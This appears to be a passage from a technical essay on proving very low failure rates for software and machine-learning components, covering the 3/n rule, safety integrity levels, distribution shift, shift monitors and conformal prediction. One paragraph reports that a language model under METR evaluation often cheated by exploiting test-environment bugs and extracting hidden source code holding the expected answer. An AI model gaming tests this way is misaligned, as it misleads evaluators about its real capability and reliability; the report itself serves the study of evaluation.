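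With this prior, the 19-in-20 reading is correct. After 3,000 clean tests, the engineer's probability that p is below 0.001 is 95.03%. The example gave 17% because most of the supplier's networks were bad. So Ladkin and Littlewood's wording is acceptable for someone with a roughly uniform prior, but not for everyone who reads the test report.

Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for continuous operation. If all failure rates are equally likely at first, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system must therefore run for 10⁹ hours without a failure before it has an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours.

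A uniform prior is unrealistic for a product that a competent company wants to sell, because it gives a 50% chance that the component fails on more than half of all demands. Littlewood and Strigini concede this, and they consider an engineer with more favourable beliefs. She wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but she can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, she reaches that even chance after a failure-free test only because she gave the system a 46% chance beforehand. The test raised her probability by about four percentage points, so a safety authority would want to know what justified the initial 46%.

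### From test hours to SILs

If a component works continuously and fails at a rate λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). The same steps give an upper bound on λ of 3/t per hour. The table shows how long a single unit would have to run without a failure.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Place in the SIL ranges | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one unit |
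|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | lenient end of SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ | strict end of SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 |
| 10⁻⁸ | lenient end of SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | strict end of SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 |

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe require 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. Ladkin and Littlewood agree about SIL 4 but require only 3 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1. The SIL 1 figures differ tenfold because Braband and Schäbe use the strict end of that level's range of failure rates. The SIL 4 figure corresponds to the lenient end of its range, so it would not support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

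An operator can collect hours faster by running many units at once, provided their failures are independent. A thousand units would still need 34 years to collect 3 × 10⁸ hours, longer than most products stay on the market. Braband and Schäbe conclude that tests or operating experience can demonstrate only low safety integrity levels, such as SIL 1. For higher levels, they want an analytical model of how the data arise, which they expect to be easier to build for sensor data with a known physical structure.

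### The case against showing very high reliability by testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system just met this limit, testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. At ten inputs a second, the program can fail on at most about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs and still meet the limit.

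Developers may still face the long wait if they repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement using formulas called reliability growth models, because each remaining fault causes failures less often than the last. Butler and Finelli fitted one of these models to an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where making the average time between failures 3.7 times as long took nearly twelve times as much testing. They also cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

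Littlewood and Strigini then look for other evidence that could justify a strong prior belief, such as the developer's record. If all ten of a developer's earlier products met their targets, a uniform prior gives the next one an 11/12 probability of doing so, which leaves an 8% chance that it doesn't. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody has verified that the old ones met their targets. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification is stronger evidence, but the proof can contain mistakes and the specification can misdescribe the world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though Littlewood and Strigini don't expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

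Under their argument, a program could still be that reliable, or even never fail, but its owners could not demonstrate this before years of use. Testing could also demonstrate small failure probabilities for some systems that rarely receive input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. They doubt that this helps in practice, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers must also check whether each answer is right.

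Faster computers have since reduced the first of these obstacles. A computer that runs a frozen network on 1,000 images a second completes three million tests in 50 minutes. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that extensive simulated testing has become feasible. They stand by their basic message because the main doubt now concerns the test harness, which feeds in the inputs and records the outputs, and the test oracle, which determines whether an answer is correct. They also reject the common belief that they set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can obtain.

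Requirements became stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that the limit for a proposed later reactor was 10⁻⁹. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating 10⁻⁹ takes three billion demands without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini describe two opposite reactions to such figures. Some engineers want to stop attaching probabilities to design faults, which they consider a waste of money that invites self-deception. Others argue that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify software by its development process alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply that neither group can show that its preferred practices prevent more accidents without making a claim about how often accidents happen. They also value the calculation because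 it sometimes reveals how little reason there is for confidence.

### Noticing failures

Step 3 of the derivation assumes that the testers notice every failure. Suppose they notice a failure only with probability d. The chance that a demand adds a failure to their records is then d · p, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(d · n)

If 3,000 tests produce no observed failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.001 when testers notice every failure, 0.002 when they notice half, and 0.01 when they notice a tenth. If they know nothing about d, the fraction of failures they notice, the tests give no bound, because testers who noticed nothing would have the same record.

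Braband and Schäbe's procedure requires a known correct answer for every test input. For the sign detector, people might mark the signs in each image, but these labels contain errors. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect network has only a 5% chance of matching all 3,000 labels. The testers will probably re-examine the images where the network and the label disagree and correct the faulty labels. But they have little reason to re-examine the images where the two agree, so they miss the failures where both are wrong. If low sun hides a sign from both the person and the network, the testers record a success. For such scenes d is close to 0, and further tests with the same labels won't help.

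Testers can estimate d by planting errors. If the reviewers catch all of 100 wrong answers mixed in with the network's own answers, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 3% of such errors. However, the planted errors must be as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange for errors that nobody has yet noticed.

Failures are even harder to notice in ordinary service, where nobody has prepared the correct answers. If the detector misses a sign but the pilot sees it and stops, there is no incident to report. Suppose only one miss in 100 leads to an incident. For an operator who counts only incidents, d is then 0.01, and 3,000 signs without an incident give a bound of 0.1, which is too weak to be useful. One failure can also hide another. If the camera cuts out just as the aircraft passes a sign that the network would have missed, maintenance staff will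 log only the camera failure. Ladkin and Littlewood call such failures masked and require engineers to find and count them. They also require that there be no false alarms.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

People can notice failures reliably only if they agree on what a failure is. Ladkin and Littlewood find that IEC 61508 has two definitions. Safety integrity concerns whether a safety function works when it should, while software safety integrity concerns only failures "in a dangerous mode". Suppose a faulty sensor briefly reports that a chemical reactor is overheating, and the program that should open a relief valve does nothing. The program has failed by the first definition but not by the second, because the reactor never overheated and no harm resulted.

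A recent test of a language model shows how much such a choice can matter. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same data.

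| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Its standard rule counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants to know how often the model will do the work as instructed. The resulting figure might be too reassuring for someone worried about what the model could do at its most capable. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which changed the inputs the estimate covered. METR also had to detect the cheating before applying any of these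 rules, so the result depends on how well it did that.

METR measured a time horizon rather than a failure probability, and its model failed often enough for the failures to be easy to find. A slight change in the definition of failure can have a larger effect when the claimed probability is very small. Suppose a component gets through three million demands without a failure, which supports an upper bound of one in a million on its failure probability. If a stricter definition counts one in 10,000 of those demands as a failure, the record contains 300 failures and the estimated failure probability is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the original bound.

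### Claims that software is proven in use

Companies often prefer to count the hours a product has already spent in service. An annex to IEC 61508 on the statistical evaluation of software gives guidelines for such "proven in use" arguments. Ladkin and Littlewood consider the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They report that assessors meet many developers who want to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL without checking whether the calculation applies.

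In one common case, a company wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a failure. This exceeds the 3 × 10⁷ hours that the 3/n rule requires for the lenient end of SIL 3, but the company must also show that its future inputs follow the same distribution as those in the logs, that it noticed every failure, and that each run starts afresh. Linux doesn't meet the last condition, because it deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so some data from the previous run remains. Although the annex recommends the method particularly for operating systems, Ladkin concludes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) that showing an operating system's reliability this way looks close to infeasible.

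Two of their examples concern influences that the logs don't reveal. Some critical software stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the recorded hours but occasionally occurs for a new customer, the software will fail for that customer despite its failure-free record. In the other example, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on satellite navigation, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

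Two samples can come from the same distribution without having any member in common. No two camera images are identical, for example, yet 3,000 test images can still be representative of the images in use. Ladkin and Littlewood note that a complete sequence of inputs to an operating system almost never occurs twice, but they go too far in arguing that the future inputs would have to be exactly the ones in the logs. Their argument does show that comparing lists of inputs cannot establish that two samples come from the same distribution, so the company has to argue from how the inputs arise.

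A message on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reports a widespread view that few companies will have enough data of the necessary quality even for SIL 2. Learned components have an advantage over operating systems here, because a frozen network that processes each image separately carries nothing over from one image to the next. A chatbot carries over earlier messages in a conversation, so engineers would have to count each whole conversation as one demand. But an airline whose aircraft have passed a million No Entry signs still doesn't know how many its detector missed unless someone has checked the recordings.

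## Matching test inputs to use, now and later

A failure bound from tests holds in use only if two conditions are met. The test inputs must be representative, meaning they come from the same distribution as the inputs the component meets in use. The inputs in use must also be stationary, meaning their distribution doesn't change over time. Either condition can fail without the other. Suppose engineers test a sign detector on photographs from the internet and install it at an airport where nothing changes. The inputs in use are stationary, but the test inputs don't represent them. Suppose they instead install it at an ordinary airport, after testing it on every sign that aircraft pass there in June. The test inputs represent use in June, but the bound may be wrong in December, when the sun is lower.

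### Getting a representative sample

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines acceptable safety using the distribution of inputs in the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. He concedes that nobody can fully characterise this distribution for a task as complex as driving. Engineers usually divide the number of failures in a test set by the number of test inputs, which treats all inputs as equally likely. Burton accepts the result as an approximation if the engineers choose inputs in roughly the proportions they expect in use. He also wants enough edge cases to reveal failures, which conflicts with matching those proportions. A system fails more often on a test set full of edge cases than in ordinary use, so engineers can convert the test result into a failure probability only if they know how common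 each edge case is in use.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, are more pessimistic. They point out that builders of image datasets typically decide which kinds of image they want, and often how many of each, then take whatever they can find, for instance with a search engine. Statisticians call this quota sampling. Its estimates are reliable only if, among other things, the choice within each kind is close to random and the collectors know each kind's true share. Goldman and Tsotsos consider these conditions implausible for many image tasks. They conclude that test sets have little statistical foundation and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead.

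Part of their argument is that there are too many possible images, at least 10⁴⁰⁰ at a resolution of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. This part is weak because the accuracy of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, which is why the 3/n rule does not include the number of possible inputs. The difficulty is sampling at random, and Goldman and Tsotsos describe one way to do it. A hospital can keep every X-ray it takes in a year, and if its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection serves as a random sample of that hospital's images. An airline could record every sign its aircraft pass. The engineers must still defend the assumptions that next year will resemble this year and that other hospitals or airports resemble the ones where the images were recorded.

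### Stationarity and ergodicity

A sequence of inputs X₁, X₂, … is strictly stationary if, for any times t₁, …, tₖ and any delay h, the inputs at those times have the same joint distribution as the inputs at times t₁ + h, …, tₖ + h. Each input then has the same distribution, so a frozen component has the same failure probability at every time. Stationary inputs need not be independent. For example, a stationary sequence of images can contain long spells of fog, so that a foggy image usually follows another foggy image.

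Images from an airport camera are not strictly stationary from hour to hour, since midnight is darker than noon. Engineers can handle such cycles by treating a whole year as one observation and asking whether successive years have the same distribution, but five years of data then give them only five observations.

Even if use is stationary, one long record may not represent the whole population. Suppose a manufacturer sells the sign detector to 100 airports where conditions never change. The detector fails on 2% of signs at the 50 airports that face the evening sun and on 0.01% at the other 50. The inputs at an airport picked at random form a stationary sequence, and the average failure probability across all 100 is about 1%. But as engineers record more signs at any one airport, the failure frequency there approaches either 2% or 0.01%.

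Ergodicity excludes this situation. A stationary sequence is ergodic if the average of any quantity over one ever longer record approaches the average over the whole population, with probability 1. For failures, this means

(1/n) · Σₜ 1(Xₜ) → p

where 1(Xₜ) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p is the failure probability in the whole population. I.i.d. inputs are always ergodic. The inputs at a randomly picked airport are not, so the manufacturer needs records from many airports. Ergodicity also sets no deadline. If a severe winter comes about once in 20 years, a record of one year will probably not include one, even though a long enough record would contain severe winters in the right proportion.

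### How the mix of inputs changes the figure

Suppose a component fails with probability 0.01 in a rare condition that makes up 0.001 of all demands, and with probability 10⁻⁶ otherwise. Its overall failure probability is

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If the rare condition becomes more common, the figure rises although the component stays the same.

| Share of demands in the rare condition | Overall failure probability |
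|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

Between the second row and the last, the failure probability rises by a factor of about 90.

The example also shows how much a few tests can matter. To demonstrate a failure probability below 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, engineers need about 273,000 failure-free tests. In a representative sample, only about 273 of these fall into the rare condition, which accounts for nine tenths of the failure probability. If the engineers accidentally omit that condition, the component has a 76% chance of passing all the tests, instead of 5%.

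### Two bounds on the change

Let P be the distribution of the test inputs, Q the distribution of the inputs in use, and F the failure region. The failure probability is P(F) in the tests and Q(F) in use. Engineers don't know F, so they need a bound that holds for any failure region.

The first bound uses the total variation distance between P and Q:

TV = ½ · Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. Since F is such a set, the failure probability can rise by at most TV:

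Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV

When the share of the rare condition rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.099. The bound on the failure probability in use is then about 0.099, roughly a hundred times the true value of 0.001.

For a claim of one in a million, this bound helps only if the two distributions agree almost perfectly. If tests show that the failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁷, the engineers must show that TV is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ to claim 10⁻⁶ in use. A new kind of input that makes up one in two million demands would use up this allowance. To rule out even one such kind with 95% confidence, they need six million inputs from use, none of them of that kind. If they also had the correct answers for those inputs, they could test the component on them directly.

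The second bound uses ratios. If no input is more than M times as frequent in use as in the tests, then

Q(F) ≤ M · P(F)

In the example M is 100, so the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻³, close to the true value of 1.0 × 10⁻³. This bound multiplies the tested figure instead of adding to it, so it still works for very small probabilities. An engineer who allows for any kind of input becoming up to ten times as common can claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ in use by demonstrating 10⁻⁷ in tests, which takes 30 million failure-free tests instead of three million.

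The ratio bound fails for inputs that never occur in the tests, because no finite M covers them. If such inputs make up a share δ of use, and M covers all the others, the bound becomes M · P(F) + δ. For a claim of one in a million, δ must be below a millionth. Engineers also can't measure M for individual images, because almost every image is new. They have to compare groups, such as rainy and dry scenes, and assume that the mix within each group stays the same. An adversary who chooses the inputs can make the ratio exceed any fixed M.

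Both bounds assume that the failure region stays the same. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not, from changes in how common each class of object is or in which classes occur at all. The right answers can also change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A program that classifies reviews by tone then misclassifies sentences it used to classify correctly. Neither bound covers this, because inputs that used to be outside the failure region are now inside it.

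### When conditions vary during the tests

Engineers sometimes assume that changing conditions during a test campaign invalidate the 3/n rule. They don't, as long as the tests are independent. Suppose test t fails with probability pₜ, which may differ from test to test, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. The chance that all n tests succeed is the product of the terms (1 − pₜ). Since the geometric mean of several numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean,

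(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

If p̄ is 3/n or more, a clean record therefore has a probability of at most about 5%, just as it would under constant conditions. For example, suppose 2,970 of 3,000 tests are so easy that the component cannot fail them, and it fails each of the other 30 with probability 0.1. The average failure probability is 0.001, and the chance of a clean record is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. With a constant failure probability of 0.001, it would be 5.0%.

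The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average failure probability over those 3,000 tests was below 0.001. But this bound may not hold in future use. If all later demands resemble the 30 difficult tests, the component will fail on each one with probability 0.1, a hundred times the bound.

### Measured losses under shift

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the road-scene dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors on ACDC, a dataset of road scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. Their main measure, mAP50, is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The table shows how far the score fell compared with clear BDD100K test images.

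| Condition | Test images | Loss of mAP50 across the five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0 to 3% |
| Snow | 496 | 16 to 24% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19 to 35% |
| Night | 487 | 50 to 63% |

Mahin and colleagues go too far in attributing the losses solely to the environment, because the two datasets they compared had different roads and different proportions of cars, buses, trucks and people, and they had no clear-weather images from ACDC. The small loss in fog suggests that changing the dataset lowers scores only slightly by itself, unless the foggy scenes were easier in other ways. Some detailed results also depend on very few objects. One detector lost 91% of its score for trucks at night, but the night images contained only 22 trucks.

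These scores don't translate directly into failure probabilities. One of the best detectors, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night, so its chance of missing a person rose from 0.45 to 0.64, a factor of 1.4. The factor is small because the detector already missed nearly half of the people in daylight. If a component that fails once in a million demands lost the same 19 percentage points, its failure probability would rise by a factor of about 190,000. The experiment doesn't show whether a component that reliable would lose as much.

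The size of the loss also depends on the measure. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares detectors that search images from drones and ground robots for landmines. Every detector lost accuracy on images from a shifted distribution. The detector that retained the most accuracy fell from 0.880 to 0.799 on mAP50, but only from 0.631 to 0.623 on a stricter measure that also rewards close-fitting boxes.

Language models lose accuracy when texts have changed from the versions in their training data. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) reports tests of eight models on six sets of reading questions, using passages that people had edited over time. The edited passages still contained all the information needed to answer. On BoolQ, one of the six sets, average accuracy was more than 30% lower for the passages least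 similar to the training versions than for the most similar ones.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied changes in what people ask, using a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. For each of 192 comparisons, they trained one model on requests from the same period, user group or place as the test requests, and another on requests from an earlier period, a different group or a different place. GPT-4o judged which model answered 100 test requests better. The last column gives the similarity of the two sets of requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of random samples from the collection averaged 0.96.

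| Difference between training and test requests | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The paper's abstract describes these results as performance drops with a "73% average loss". That figure is the share of comparisons that the shifted models lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose most comparisons and still give acceptable answers. The results for user groups and places are so lopsided that someone should repeat the experiment with human judges.

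The similarity scores predict the losses badly. Requests from different user groups were more alike than requests from different periods, yet the shifted models lost twice as often in the user-group comparisons as in the time comparisons. The design may partly explain this. In the time comparisons, the rival models also trained on earlier requests, whereas in the user-group comparisons, the rivals shared no source of requests with the shifted models. Still, the result is a reason not to infer the harm from the size of a shift.

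Such losses had already appeared on older benchmarks. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* mentions WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts on which models did consistently worse outside their training domain. Goldman and Tsotsos cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections using the original procedure, and classifiers did much worse on the new images. So even a careful attempt to draw from the same distribution can fail.

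### Drift, retraining and feedback

Besides representative data, Braband and Schäbe require that the operating environment of a learned component "must not change". No real railway meets this requirement literally, since trees grow and operators buy new trains. The 3/n rule still holds after any change that neither makes inputs in the failure region more frequent nor alters the right answers. But engineers who don't know the failure region can't tell which changes meet this condition, so the strict wording is understandable. They could instead limit how much more frequent any kind of input may become, and weaken the claimed figure accordingly.

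Slow changes are easy to overlook when an operator averages over a whole record. Suppose the rare condition from the earlier example makes up 0.001 of demands in the first year and its share doubles every year. The average failure probability over the first five years is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, but the probability in the sixth year is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, about five times as high.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds such drift in three large collections of training text. Their vocabulary, topics, grammar and meaning shifted systematically over time, and models did best on texts written close in time to their training data. The paper therefore proposes treating an evaluation as a forecast of later performance. Forecasts that used the dates of the data led to substantially better decisions about which model to deploy than an evaluation that ignored them. This is a sensible way to choose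 between models, but it relies on the trend continuing, which is itself a regularity assumption.

Developers often respond to drift by retraining, which restarts the count of failure-free demands, as Littlewood and Strigini's objection to repairs implies. If a component meets 100,000 demands a month and its developers retrain it monthly, each version can reach a bound on failure probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁵ before the next one replaces it, even if someone checks every answer. The developers can quickly replay old recordings to the new version, but these represent past inputs, and the developers retrained because the inputs had changed. Braband and Schäbe exclude systems that continue to learn during operation because they consider the problem far more complicated.

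A component can also change its own inputs. Developers often test a new component in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but its outputs have no effect. Suppose pilots slow down when low sun makes signs hard to read. In shadow mode, the sign detector then gets plenty of images of each sign. Once the alert is active, pilots may rely on it and stop slowing down, so the detector gets fewer images of the signs that are hard to detect. The shadow-mode tests would then no longer represent the inputs the detector receives.

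Users of language models may adapt in a similar way. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of requests and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to include more detailed instructions about format. They suggest that users' expectations change as they learn what the models can do. If so, any successful model will gradually shift the distribution of requests away from the one its developers tested it on. So small a sample cannot prove this, and new users with different habits could produce the same pattern.

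### Restricting where the component works

Engineers can try to keep the distribution stable by letting the component run only under certain conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, show how to set such limits for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and trace it back to measurable conditions. For example, they divide rain into light, moderate and heavy, where heavy means at least 0.77 cm an hour, and fog into five grades, the worst with visibility below 60 metres. They then refine the limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives.

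Some of the refined limits look doubtful. One rule permits fast driving in heavy rain only if the fog value is at most about 2,600. If this value is the visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of limits, the rule permits the drive in poor visibility but not in good visibility. The tree may have picked up chance patterns in the simulated drives. A boundary like this needs an independent physical reason before a safety case relies on it.

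A restricted domain also limits which inputs occur, but not how often each one occurs. A dry year and a wet year can both stay within a limit on rainfall per hour. If the component fails more often in heavy but permitted rain, its failure probability differs between the two years.

The system must also recognise when it has left the domain. In the weighting example, suppose the rare condition makes up a tenth of demands and the operator forbids it. If a monitor misses 1% of these demands and the system fails on 1% of those missed, they add 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, to the failure probability. This is a hundredth of what the rare condition would add without a monitor, but still ten times too high for a claim of one in a million. To support that claim, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 of these demands.

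### Reweighting and separate estimates

If engineers know the failure probability in each situation, they can update the overall figure whenever the mix changes, without assuming stationarity across situations. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes such a method. The engineers divide the inputs into classes and monitor how often each occurs. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of demands and the component has passed tᵢ tests in it without a failure, the class contributes

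wᵢ / (2 + tᵢ)

to the estimated failure probability. The term 1/(2 + tᵢ) is the average failure probability after tᵢ clean tests under a uniform prior.

Suppose a component has passed 998 tests in a rare class that makes up 0.001 of inputs, and 999,998 tests on everything else. Its estimated failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the rare class's share rises to 0.1, the estimate rises to about 10⁻⁴. Reweighting the existing results shows that the rare class needs more tests, but to bring the estimate back down, the engineers still have to run roughly 90,000 more tests in that class without a failure.

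Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply a similar idea to learned components and also track how much evidence supports each estimate. They trained a detector on BDD100K and counted the people it found in the 10,000 validation images, grouped by weather and time of day.

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
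| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

The overall figure doesn't show how poorly the detector performs in fog. The fog result is imprecise because it comes from only 22 people, but even the upper end of a standard 95% interval, which runs from about 0.08 to 0.45, is well below the overall figure. A detector that finds about a quarter of the people is not adequate, although Herd and colleagues use this situation as an example of apparently adequate performance that needs more testing. An operator should not use the detector in fog at dawn until there is better evidence.

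The method depends on assigning each image to the right situation, and even a small share of errors can greatly change the estimates for rare situations. Under the formula used by Herd and colleagues, if 1% of clear-day cases are mistakenly assigned to fog, the fog estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.51. If 10% are, it rises to 0.63, and the table barely shows the weakness in fog. Herd and colleagues tested such mistakes by moving some clear-day evidence into rarer situations, and they call the method robust to moderate errors, which is too optimistic for rare situations.

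Herd and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation with eight situations, and after 5,000 cycles its estimates had converged towards the true failure rates. But each simulated situation had a fixed failure rate, which is the assumption most open to doubt in practice. They acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night, and that their method never discounts old evidence. It also omits situations that nobody has listed. Finer categories help with the clustering, but twenty conditions with two values each give about a million situations, most of them with no data.

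Engineers don't need to know how common each situation is if they require every situation to meet the target separately, because the overall failure probability is a weighted average and can't exceed the highest probability for any one situation. With eight situations and a target of one in a million, this takes 24 million failure-free tests instead of three million. The requirement protects against any change in how common the listed situations are, but not against changes within them.

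### Detecting a shift

Another response is to watch for shifts during operation and stop relying on the component when one occurs. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, use a method called SafeML for this purpose in a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles that read traffic signs. It works as follows:

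1. SafeML computes the Wasserstein distance between the current input and the training data. Roughly speaking, this is the least average distance by which one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other.
2. It draws many random samples from the training data and computes their distances too.
3. It calculates the share of these samples that lie at least as far from the training data as the current input does. This share is the p-value.
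4. It does this for the red, green and blue parts of the image and flags the input as unreliable if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less.
5. The vehicle then switches to a simpler way of keeping its distance that does not rely on the sign.

The fourth step follows the paper's formula, although one sentence in the text requires all three colours to deviate. With the formula, up to 3% of checks raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The method can also miss shifts that hardly affect the colours, such as a new sign with a different meaning.

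A detector that looks for changes in the overall mix of inputs needs many samples to notice a small rise in a rare but important condition. If the condition's share rises from 0.001 to 0.1, a hundred images are enough, since they contain about ten examples instead of the usual 0.1. But a rise from 0.001 to 0.002, which nearly doubles the failure probability in the weighting example, takes about 12,000 images to detect. If the share doubles from 10⁻⁵ instead, detection takes about 1.2 million images. The last two figures assume a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 90% chance of noticing the change, and perfect recognition of the condition.

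For a claim of one in a million, the most serious case is a new condition in which the component always fails. If that condition makes up one in a million inputs, the monitor must process three million images to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one example. By then, the component has failed three times on average. A monitor can prevent these failures if it recognises each strange image as it arrives, but the safety case then depends on how often the monitor misses one, which engineers also have to test.

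The component's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a monitor. Mahin and colleagues checked whether, for example, detections with a stated confidence of 80% were correct about 80% of the time. For YOLO11m, the average discrepancy fell from 0.021 in clear daylight to 0.014 at night, although the detector missed far more people at night. A pedestrian the detector misses completely has no confidence score, so the check doesn't count those misses.

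### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction allows for a component's mistakes by adding alternatives to its answer. For a network that identifies traffic signs, engineers first run it on n calibration images with known answers and score each image by how little confidence the network gave to the correct answer. To limit errors to a rate α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold. For a new image, the system reports every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold, for example "speed limit 30 or 80".

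If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The reported set therefore contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, however good or bad the network is. This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but very low error rates require many calibration images. For an error rate of one in a million, the engineers need at least 999,999. With fewer, the procedure must report every possible answer to keep its guarantee.

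The guarantee is also an average over all situations. An error rate of 0.001 allows every reported set to be wrong in a condition that makes up 0.001 of inputs. If that condition later makes up a tenth of inputs, a tenth of the sets will be wrong.

Weighted versions of the method are meant to handle such shifts. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the engineers know how much more or less common each input has become, they can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores with these ratios. But in practice they have to estimate the ratios, and they have no calibration scores for entirely new kinds of input.

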